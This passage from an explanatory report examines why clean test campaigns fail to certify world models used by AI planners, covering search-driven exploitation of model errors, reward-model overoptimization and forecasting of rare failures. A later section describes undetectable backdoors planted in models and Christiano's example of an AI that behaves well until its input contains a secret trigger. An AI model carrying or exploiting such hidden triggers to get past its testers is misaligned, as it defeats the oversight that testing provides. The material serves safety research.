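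Aguilar Martín made this precise by assuming that a change in the input changes the true outcome and the prediction each by at most *L* times as much. The model's error can then change by at most 2*L* per unit of distance. If the error is *η* at some input, it therefore exceeds a tolerance *ε* at every allowed input closer than (*η* − *ε*)/(2*L*).

For example, suppose that *L* is 10, the tolerance is 5 centimetres, and the warehouse model is wrong by 6 metres at one point. By the formula, the model would fail the test from any starting position within about 30 centimetres of that point, so a falsifier wouldn't have to find the exact spot.

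The glass door breaks this assumption. A robot that stops just short of the door is unaffected, while one that goes slightly further stops dead. No finite *L* describes that jump, so the formula doesn't imply any errors nearby, and a program that lacks the rule for the door can be exactly right everywhere else. The same is true of the cart's wall, which sets the speed to zero on contact. The formula still applies to more gradual boundaries, such as a motor reaching its maximum force, where the slope changes but *L* is finite.

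Aguilar Martín replaced the wall at position 4 with a smooth patch of extra drag that the model left out. Random runs revealed this error 18% of the time, compared with 14% for the wall. The weaker version of the patch did not hurt the planner's performance. With the stronger version, the planner with the faulty model did better than the one with the correct model, which predicted the slowdown and often went for the smaller reward.

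Smoothness helps less than this example may suggest, for two reasons:

- **More dimensions leave more room for errors.** If every input ranges over 10 units, the error in the warehouse example has to fill at least about one part in 5,000 of a space with three inputs. With ten inputs, it can fill less than one part in a trillion.
- **The formula limits the size of the faulty region, and a falsifier needs to reach it.** A fairly large region can still be somewhere that random runs almost never go.

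Aguilar Martín measured the second problem on the cart. If both the true dynamics and the model have an *L* of at most 5.77, a clean acceptance test rules out, at a stated level of confidence, an error as large as the wall's throughout a region around the tested points. Only 1.9% of the exploited planner's queries to the model fell inside that region, so the test established nothing about the other 98%. The real wall also violates the smoothness assumption.

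He counted queries because they include futures that the planner only considers. If the planner never queries the model where the model is wrong, it gets the same answers as it would from a perfect model and makes the same choices. The probability of at least one faulty answer during an episode therefore limits how much the planner can lose, as a fraction of the range of possible returns. Counting only the actions taken would miss some losses. For example, if a map shows a wall where there is none, the robot takes a longer route and never encounters the error.

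These small experiments come from a single-author preprint. Aguilar Martín designed all three simulated systems (the cart, a pendulum with a hard stop and a point moving among sticky patches) to display the effect. The systems have no random disturbances, and he tested only two kinds of planner, in one configuration each. He says the experiments don't establish how common such errors are in systems that other people have specified. But they do show that a model can pass a random test, be exactly right almost everywhere, and still lead a planner to lose nearly all its reward.

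### Text world models on chosen inputs

Some newer world models predict the text a computer terminal will display after a command, so that an AI agent can check the command before running it. Earlier evaluations used typical terminal sessions. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) instead chose inputs they expected to be difficult.

They used a language model to write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven suspected causes of error, and ran them in an isolated test environment to get reference results. They then asked two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, to predict each script's output and its exit code, a number that shows whether the script succeeded. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 91% of the scripts and the output for 48%. Code World Model predicted the exit code correctly for 77% and the output for 23%. The table shows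 how often each model predicted the output exactly.

| Cause of error | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the outside environment, such as the network | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Randomness, or processes finishing in an unpredictable order | 31% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge, such as which software version is installed | 41% | 9% |
| Running time | 48% | 31% |
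| Misleading names or structure in the code | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions embedded in the script's text | 96% | 55% |

Imgrund and colleagues think that better models could fix the problems with long output, misleading code and embedded instructions. They regard the other four as largely built in, because the information needed for a correct prediction is missing from the input or takes as much computation to obtain as running the script. One example is running time, which both models underestimated in 95% of cases. Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, although 21% of the scripts were still running after an hour.

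The study gives no score for ordinary scripts under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how much worse the models do on chosen inputs. But it does show how much a score depends on the mix of scripts. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. Suppose that 2% of a falsifier's scripts run out of time or memory and the rest finish normally. The model's error rate is then about 4%. If a planner chooses such scripts 25 times as often, so that they make up half of its scripts, the same model's error rate is 27%.

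Both models tended to predict success for scripts that failed or ran out of resources. An agent that runs only the commands predicted to succeed would run these scripts, whereas a wrong prediction of failure would only make it skip a good command.

The overall percentages don't measure failure rates in normal use, because the researchers chose an equal split between seven causes and counted any difference in the output as an error, even a harmless one. They also knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model. Still, the results show that intuition is a poor guide to where a model is weak. Misleading code and embedded instructions are well-known weaknesses of language models, but they caused Qwen-AgentWorld the least trouble.

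### What it would take to match the planner

The most demanding approach would be to cover every planner that anyone might deploy. Suppose there are *K* possible courses of action. The falsifier's probabilities add up to 1, so at least one course has a probability of 1/*K* or less. A planner that always takes that course makes *C* at least *K*, and the bound then falls below 1 only after more than 3*K* clean tests. With that many tests, the falsifier could have tried every course three times. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about offline learning, where a coefficient that holds for all policies requires data that adequately cover every situation and action.

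Matching one known planner is much easier, and the match doesn't have to be perfect. If each of the falsifier's tests has a 10% chance of coming from the planner's own action distribution, *C* can't exceed 10, whatever the other tests are. So 10,000 tests from this mix with no errors limit the planner's error probability to 0.3%. The obvious way to produce tests from the planner's distribution is to run the planner itself.

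A planner chooses its actions from its model's predictions, so its action distribution depends on the model under test. The cart's planner never hit the wall in 20 episodes when its model included the wall, wherever the wall was, but it always did with the faulty model. A falsifier that copied the right planner but ran it with an accurate model would therefore have missed the error. Recordings of skilled human drivers would miss it too, since people who can see the wall don't drive into it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) accounts for this dependence by defining concentrability for a particular policy and model together.

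Because of this dependence, the tests also stop matching the planner when the model is repaired. Suppose the falsifier finds the glass door and the team adds it to the map. The planner now takes the 60-metre route around the partition, which it never chose before, so tests drawn from its earlier behaviour include few or no runs there. Retraining a learned model or giving the planner a new goal can have the same effect. The bound therefore applies only if the tests match how the planner will act with the final model, on the kinds of task it will receive.

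Checking that a match is good enough is also difficult. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the concentrability coefficient can't be computed exactly from data because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. Practitioners use approximate checks instead, such as estimates of the ratio. A team testing a world model has an advantage because it knows its own planner and can record the planner's choices. But *C* is the largest ratio over all courses, and a sample of those choices can easily miss the rare course where the ratio is highest.

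## What if the deployed planner searches harder than the falsifier did?

A planner can run into errors that the falsifier missed just by searching through more actions of the same kinds. If one random route in 100,000 leads to the glass door, a falsifier that tries 10,000 routes has, as before, about a 90% chance of missing it. A planner that considers a million routes has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it.

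A planner can evaluate a million candidates quickly. At 9,000 candidates per plan, the figure from Tian and colleagues, it needs about 110 plans. A robot that replans once a minute makes that many in under two hours.

A clean campaign alone isn't enough for this calculation, because it requires the error rate. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of the rate, gives a rough estimate. After 10,000 clean tries, the chance that the next million will also be clean is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. Good independent reasons to trust the model would raise that figure, but the campaign doesn't provide them.

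### Why a planner picks the errors it meets

A faulty route does harm only if the planner drives it. Only one random route in 100,000 leads into the door, so a planner that drew a million routes and drove 110 of them at random would have about a 0.1% chance of ever hitting it. But the planner drives the best-scoring route in each batch of 9,000, and a faulty route scores best because the model predicts a 15-metre drive, while the route around the partition takes 60 metres. About 8.6% of batches contain a faulty route, so the planner drives into the door on about one plan in 12.

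Suppose a planner picks one of *n* candidate courses of action, each drawn the way the falsifier draws them. The planner can only choose a course it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given course at least once in *n* tries is at most *n* times the chance of drawing it in one. So *C*, the largest ratio between the planner's and the falsifier's probability of trying the same course, is at most *n*, and *N* clean tests limit the planner's error probability to 3*n*/*N*. For *n* = 9,000, the 10,000 clean tests give a limit of 2.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 2.7 million clean tests.

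The bound allows for the worst case, in which every faulty course outscores every sound one. Many errors instead make a course look worse than it is, so the planner doesn't choose it. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, even if the model overestimates as often as it underestimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a person who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, yet the chosen option tends to disappoint. The proof is short:

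1. Call the chosen option A and the truly best option B.
2. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, or the person would have chosen B.
3. A's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best.
4. So A's estimate exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's.
5. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's estimate is right on average. A's estimate is therefore too high on average or, at best, correct.

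The effect is largest when all the options are equally good, because only the errors then determine which one the person picks. If the errors are also independent and Gaussian, the average disappointment equals the average of the largest of *n* random errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for up to ten options, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives figures for larger numbers.

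| Number of options (*n*) | Average largest error, in standard deviations | √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 |

The last column is the usual rule of thumb. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives it as an upper limit that holds even if the errors are dependent, and as the value the true average approaches as *n* grows very large. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it as an estimate at ordinary values of *n* because it is too high.

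By this table, searching harder makes the largest error a planner meets only slightly bigger. Considering a million options instead of 10,000 adds only one standard deviation. If the warehouse model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the largest grows from about 39 to 49 centimetres.

Two features of real plans make the curse milder still. Smith and Winkler point out that errors shared between options matter less. If the model overestimates the battery by the same amount on every route, their ranking doesn't change. The disappointment also shrinks when some options are much better than others, because the person is then more likely to pick the one that really is best.

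Searching harder than the falsifier did can be much worse for some error distributions. Nobel lists the only three patterns that the largest of many independent errors, suitably rescaled, can settle into. They correspond to thin-tailed errors such as Gaussian ones, errors with a hard maximum, and heavy-tailed errors, where very large values are rare but much more likely than under a Gaussian. DasGupta and colleagues show that for the Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, the median of the largest of *n* errors is about 0.46 × *n*, so searching a hundred times as many candidates makes the median largest error about a hundred times as large.

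The glass door fits none of these patterns well. The largest error stays near zero until the planner tries one of the few routes through the opening, then jumps to 6 metres.

### Searches go where the model knows least

In Smith and Winkler's simplest examples, all the estimates are equally reliable. When some are less reliable than others, the curse can push a search towards the worst-understood options and lead to a bad choice. A comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

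A world model of a warehouse is least reliable in the areas that the mapping team visited least. The falsifier may find no errors in the well-mapped aisles, while a planner that ranks every route by predicted score is biased towards routes through poorly mapped ones.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and using Bayes' theorem to combine it with a prior estimate, which pulls the least reliable estimates down the most. In the example, someone who knew that the nine boxes were unreliable and usually held about 45 coins would choose the box marked 50. But how well the correction works depends on how well the person knows which estimates are unreliable. The team that left out the glass door believes its map is accurate to 5 centimetres in the opening, as it is everywhere else, so the correction would barely change that route's score.

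Judging a plan by the score that selected it would also be a mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy has a true gain of zero, yet the fitted model predicts a definite gain for the policy it ranks best.

### When more search makes the results worse

The curse explains why a plan falls short of its prediction, but the shortfall might be acceptable if searching harder still produced better plans. In the simplest model it does. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian, with equal variance. Then the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, and its score is too high by the same amount. With a million candidates, both figures rise to 3.4.

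That can still matter for a safety guarantee. If the verifier allows for errors of up to three standard deviations, the average plan from the smaller search stays within that allowance, but the average plan from the larger search exceeds it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that the true quality can fall too. They studied reward models, which predict how highly people will rate a language model's answer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they searched harder for answers that a small model rated highly, the large model's rating rose at first and then fell, while the small model's rating kept rising. As they point out, simple noise of the kind described above could not cause that fall, so something else must have contributed.

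The fall was also predictable. One of the searches, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. The true rating followed the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and *d* measures how far the search has moved from the language model's ordinary answers. (*d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The true rating peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at *d* = *α*/*β*.

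The formula was chosen after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions held up when the search was extended to *n* = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than it sounds because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, from about 2.4 to 3.2 in this case.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and *K* is the permitted divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, more search brings no further gain. For best-of-*n*, *K* is close to log *n*, so, ignoring constants, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of candidates for the extra search to improve performance.

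### More planning on released world models

Tian and colleagues looked for the same effect in planning. They tested three world models that other researchers had released: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. These models convert camera images into a compact internal representation and predict how it will change. The goal is also an image, and most tests used the cross-entropy method as the planner, with the settings described earlier.

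The plan was run in the simulator after every round, not only at the end. On a task called Wall, in which the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the planner's success rate on 148 problems rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted end and the goal, kept falling even as the success rate dropped. The drops in success on two other tasks were smaller, from 68% to 64% for moving a cube with a robot arm and from 80% to 77% for a second two-room task.

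To measure how often this happens, they defined the planner's adversarial rate. Of the problems that the planner solves after at least one round, this is the fraction that its final plan fails. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six.

The test needs no change to the planner, and Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first look. But 50 problems with 30 rounds each take 1,500 runs in the reference. A low rate from so few problems is weak evidence. DINO-WM had an adversarial rate of zero on one task, with 50 problems solved, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 6%.

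#### Why the plans went wrong

On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned a mixture of the two and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After they retrained the model with corrected positions, its success rate rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%.

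The faulty model had a normal error rate on held-out data, so the usual accuracy check would have passed it. The error became serious only as the search went on. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also showed up in their true costs. By round 20, 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's mistakes.

Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped somewhat on Wall, reducing the adversarial rate to 37%. It made no difference on the cube task, because only 3% of the actions were outside that range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted badly. A falsifier that checks each action separately against its normal range would miss such a plan.

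#### Why the model's own predictions don't reveal it

One defence would be to detect bad plans before running them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this, measuring how often each ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Chance is 50%. On Wall, the predicted cost achieved 51%, and the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example achieved 47%. The best result from any score was 63%, on both Wall and the cube task.

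These scores fail because the planner has already selected for what they measure. It chooses a bad plan because the plan's predicted end looks like a real image of the goal. On every problem where a successful plan could be compared with a later failing one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

#### The round-trip check

Their repair checks whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states predicted for it. They train a small network on ordinary data to infer the action that led from one state to the next. During planning, this network infers the actions from the predicted states, and any difference from the planned actions worsens the plan's score. For example, a plan that commands a total push of 10 units drops in the ranking if its predicted states look like the result of a push of 5.

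The tested models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the five actions, which works better than trying to recover each one. The table shows the results for the seven combinations with a high adversarial rate. MPPI is another common sampling planner.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
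|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The check improved all seven, five of them by a statistically significant amount, and added only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time in the measured cases. It also beat the alternatives tested. Stopping at the best round gave 56% on Wall, and penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61%.

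The check didn't help the six combinations with a low adversarial rate. Success was lower with the check in five of them, in one case 52% against 67%, and Tian and colleagues recommend not using it on such planners. The check also helped less when the agent could replan after seeing where it had ended up. On Wall, success was then 89% with the check and 88% without it, partly because the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

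The check has no reference to compare predictions against, so it can only penalise those that don't fit the planned actions. It would probably pass the warehouse robot's route through the glass door, because the model predicts that driving forwards moves the robot forwards, which fits the planned actions. The tasks are also simulated ones in which failure means not reaching a goal, so they don't show how often longer planning breaks a safety rule.

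### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

If a planner only does more of what the falsifier did, testers can sometimes forecast what it will find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for language models, which developers test on perhaps a thousand prompts before they answer billions. The method uses near misses as well as failures. It works like this:

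1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This can be tiny but is rarely zero.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p* and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the fraction of test prompts that scored at least as high, and plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
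4. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the *n* prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, and assumes that the scores have the thin-tailed pattern from Nobel's list.

They tested the method on prompts asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of just the top ten. On multiple-choice questions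 about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim. But the method can reveal a risk of failures that never occurred in the tests, which counting failures can't do.

The same idea would work for some world models. Suppose a falsifier with a tolerance of 5 centimetres runs 10,000 random drives and finds no violation. The mismatches it recorded exceeded 2 centimetres on one drive in 100, 3 centimetres on one in 1,000, and 4 centimetres on one in 10,000. If this pattern continues, one drive in 100,000 will exceed the tolerance, and a planner that considers a million routes will meet about ten of them. So the falsifier's data suggest that the planner will find violations, even though the falsifier found none.

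Another family of methods, which includes the Good–Turing estimate, works from how often a campaign finds something new.

Extending the line is risky even if the search stays the same. The line is fitted to only ten points, so the forecast varies a lot with the particular test set, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested forecasts only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, so their suggestion that the line would hold for billions of prompts is untested. The method fails completely for the glass door, or the wall in Aguilar Martín's cart example, because there are no near misses to fit and the forecast would be zero for any number of runs.

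### How quickly a clean result goes out of date

The value of a clean test campaign depends on the planner, which often changes even when the model doesn't. Suppose a team runs 2.7 million clean tests, enough to limit the error probability of a planner with 9,000 candidates to 1%. Under the worst-case bound, this limit rises in proportion to the number of candidates. If faster hardware lets the planner consider ten times as many candidates each year, the limit rises to 10% after one year and 100% after two. At that point the campaign no longer supports any claim about the planner's error probability, even though nobody has found a new error.

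The forecasting method gives a slower decline when the mismatches follow a straight line. In the example with the drives, each tenfold increase in candidates makes the worst mismatch only a centimetre larger, so a team with a 10-centimetre safety margin would have room for a planner with about 10 billion candidates. It therefore matters a lot whether the mismatches grow gradually or come from something like a missing door, and the team can't tell which from the clean result alone.

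The number of candidates a planner considers can also be a misleading measure of how hard it searches. On Wall, Tian and colleagues' planner succeeded 45% of the time with 900 candidates in each of 30 rounds (27,000 in total), but only 28% of the time with the usual 300 candidates in each of 60 rounds (18,000 in total). Each round samples near the best candidates from the one before, so later rounds search places that the first round would hardly ever reach, and a forecast fitted to random samples doesn't apply to them.

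### When the new planner searches in a different way

Testers can sometimes allow for the same search running longer, but a different kind of search is much harder to allow for. Gao and colleagues found this with reward models when they used both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Under reinforcement learning, the true rating followed a different formula, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), and the same improvement needed far more divergence. They concluded that divergence works well for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method but shouldn't be used to compare them between methods.

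The adversarial rate also depended on the planner in Tian and colleagues' tests. On Wall, JEPA-WM's rate was 14% with the cross-entropy method and 32% with MPPI, and DINO-WM's was 52% and 68%. On the cube task, the two planners had almost the same rates. A team that had tested JEPA-WM on Wall with only the cross-entropy method would have underestimated the rate under MPPI, and could not have known this from its own results.

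Jones and colleagues had two language models write the test prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, Sonnet's most effective prompt beat Haiku's, and the gap widened as the number of prompts grew. Each model needed its own fitted line, and Jones and colleagues used these lines to forecast which model would find the most effective prompt for a given budget. The forecasts were not very reliable. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner, and in 79% of the settings where the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

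A more capable searcher doesn't always exploit a model more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, searching against the same reward model. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from the search. But the true rating peaked at almost the same *d* for both, and the gap between predicted and true ratings was about the same.

A better method can sometimes be expressed as a larger number of tests for the old one. On the block-pushing task from Shi and colleagues, random sampling would need about 440 tests to succeed as often as their method did with 64, if every search had the same chance of success per test. Their method was therefore equivalent to about seven times as many random tests. A team could use this multiplier to update an old campaign, but it holds only for errors that random sampling can reach at a reasonable rate.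 For the cart, the multiplier grew from about 3 to about 420 as the wall moved further away. If the old search can't reach an error at all, no multiplier is large enough, and there may also be errors that no practical search could find.

This suggests a rule for when an old result still counts. If the new planner uses the same method with more candidates or a faster computer, the team can update the result with the bound or the fitted line. If the planner starts to use gradients, take suggestions from a language model or learn from earlier searches, the team should treat the campaign as out of date and run a new one. In doubtful cases, it can run the old and new searches on the same model with the same budget. If the new search's highest mismatches are well above the line fitted to the old search, the forecast no longer applies.

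Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing the measurement after deployment. Operators could track the highest score so far and use the line to estimate how much longer the system can run before a failure becomes likely. A warehouse team could do the same with the largest mismatch between predicted and actual positions. This would reveal errors that grow gradually, such as those caused by a worn wheel or a slippery floor, but the glass door would not appear in the record until the robot hit it.

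## Are there errors that no affordable search could find before deployment?

Random runs hit the furthest wall in Aguilar Martín's cart experiment about once in 400 tries, so a falsifier with more runs or a better method would find it. Some errors would escape even then, because the input that exposes the error may be infeasible to compute, the situation that triggers it may not exist until after deployment, or the reference may contain the same error as the world model.

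### Errors that take too much computation to find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of customers. But the company could build in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the requested amount, and sell the secret to applicants.

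Some backdoors can be proved undetectable, but each proof depends on an unproven assumption. The proofs differ in which assumption they need and in what the tester can access.

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption | What no efficient tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original and the backdoored model, to run on any input | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Find one input on which the two models differ |
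| The model's full description and its training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| The same | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type | The planted clique problem is hard | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

"Efficient" means that an algorithm's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Much of modern cryptography relies on assumptions of this kind.

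The first row describes something very close to a falsification campaign. The falsifier has a perfect reference, the original model, which it can run on any input, yet it still finds nothing. The theorems cover classifiers with two possible answers, but a similar backdoor looks possible in a world model, since images and long action sequences are large enough to hide a small trigger.

Cryptographers often choose keys that take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to break, or about 10²² years at a billion attempts a second. A test campaign has essentially no chance of finding an error hidden this well, so finding no errors barely changes the probability that one exists.

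The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument about testers who search for inputs that make an AI behave badly and retrain it on whatever they find. Suppose the AI behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. The testers can check proposed factors with one multiplication but have no way to compute them, so they could understand exactly what the AI does and still be unable to produce the input that triggers the bad behavior. If someone later publishes the factors, the AI may encounter them and start to misbehave. A world model could have the same flaw, predicting correctly until an input contains the factors and then predicting that every plan succeeds.

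Christiano's workaround is to let the testers reason about a description of an input, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". They can then conclude that the AI would misbehave on such a text without having to produce one. But the testers can't always tell whether any real input fits a description, so they may reject a sound system over a condition that could never arise. And if someone has deliberately scrambled the program, it may also be infeasible to work out from the code what condition triggers the misbehaviour.

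A stronger planner won't necessarily do better than the falsifier here. By the first theorem, no efficient procedure without the key, including a planner searching for high-scoring actions, can find these errors. So the main danger is that someone with the key puts the trigger in front of the robot, or that an answer becomes public.

Errors that are moderately hard to find are more of a problem for planning, because a fleet of robots can evaluate far more candidate plans in a few weeks than a falsifier can test.

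### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

The theorems show that a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, but they give no reason to expect honest training to produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result for testers with full access as a proof of concept. It applies to networks whose first layer stays random, and they do not establish whether those backdoors would survive further training.

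Christiano gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training would build a sophisticated hidden mechanism by accident. Training improves only the parts of a model that affect its results on the training data, so a part that never runs there cannot become capable. This is a good argument against hidden mechanisms, but it doesn't apply to the missing wall, because the faulty cart model simply has one rule fewer than the correct one, and leaving out a rule requires no mechanism.

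A team that trains its own world model on its own data can therefore worry much less about backdoors than about omissions. A team that downloads a model is in the bank's position, and so is a team that has an AI write the model, if that AI might be working against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs, partly because people can read and audit the result. An auditor would probably notice a check for the factors of a 617-digit number in a short program, but might well miss it in a large or scrambled one.

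Dalrymple and colleagues also cite cryptographically hidden backdoors as a reason not to rely on testing to show that an AI is safe. The same objection applies to testing the world model that their own guarantee depends on.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs whether or not you can see any. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply this idea to backdoors. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round to zero at some limit, and gets a random 15% of its sums wrong. To calculate *x* + *y* reliably:

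1. Pick a random number *u*.
2. Use the program to calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*.
3. Use it again to add the two results. The *u*'s cancel, which leaves *x* + *y*.
4. Repeat with new values of *u* and take the most common answer.

Each round uses the program three times, so each round gives the right answer at least 55% of the time. Repeating the rounds makes a wrong final answer very unlikely, even if nobody knows which sums the program gets wrong.

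Something similar works for a learned model if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. For a suspicious input, the method picks two random inputs on a straight line with it, runs the model on those two, and extends the line through their outputs to estimate the answer. It repeats this and takes the median. The method never uses the model's output for the suspicious input, which a backdoor may control. The guarantee covers every input, including those chosen by an attacker or a planner.

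Extending the line magnifies small errors. To get an answer within *δ*, a model with *n* inputs must already be accurate to *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 inputs and a target of 10 centimetres, that is 0.05 millimetres. A refined version needs somewhat less accuracy, but assumes that nobody has tampered with the noise in the true answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for cases where the true function is close to a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. A user can check the model's average accuracy with a few random samples. The methods assume that the true function has the required form, and the guarantee fails if it doesn't.

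It fails for a warehouse or a cart with a wall, at least in the places that matter. Suppose the cart's motion is nearly linear except for the 1% of inputs that involve the wall. The theorem tolerates a few exceptions, but the method then rebuilds each answer from random other inputs, nearly all of them away from the wall. It would predict that the cart passes through the wall, even if the original model had the wall right. This is consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, who promise only that answers are accurate on average and that tampering can't change them by much. The method could remove a planted falsehood from a world model, but it would also remove rare truths, and it can't add a door that the original model lacked.

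### Estimating a rare output without an example

A team that can't find an input that triggers a failure may still be able to estimate how often such inputs would occur. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues need test inputs that show at least some tendency to fail. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that don't need such inputs. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but because the codes behave like random numbers, the probability of any particular one is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

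The experiments tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate, for eight kinds of random text, how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction. The chosen tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, established with 4.3 billion runs per model and text type. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

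One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. The other group uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The best method in this second group records the activations for random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and joins every first part to every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token, so the method works even if no real input produces it.

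Searches and activation-based methods both did better than random sampling. The activation-based methods might find errors that no search could reach, but they were less accurate than the searches in this setting, where search was possible.

Parulekar and Liu found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that the searches often fail for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. The recombining method tends to overestimate, because parts that are uncorrelated may still depend on each other. Their own method treats a rare event as a chain of more likely ones, just as a one-in-a-billion event is about as likely as 30 coin tosses all landing heads. It starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, explores around them and repeats. The product of the proportions kept at each stage is the estimated probability.

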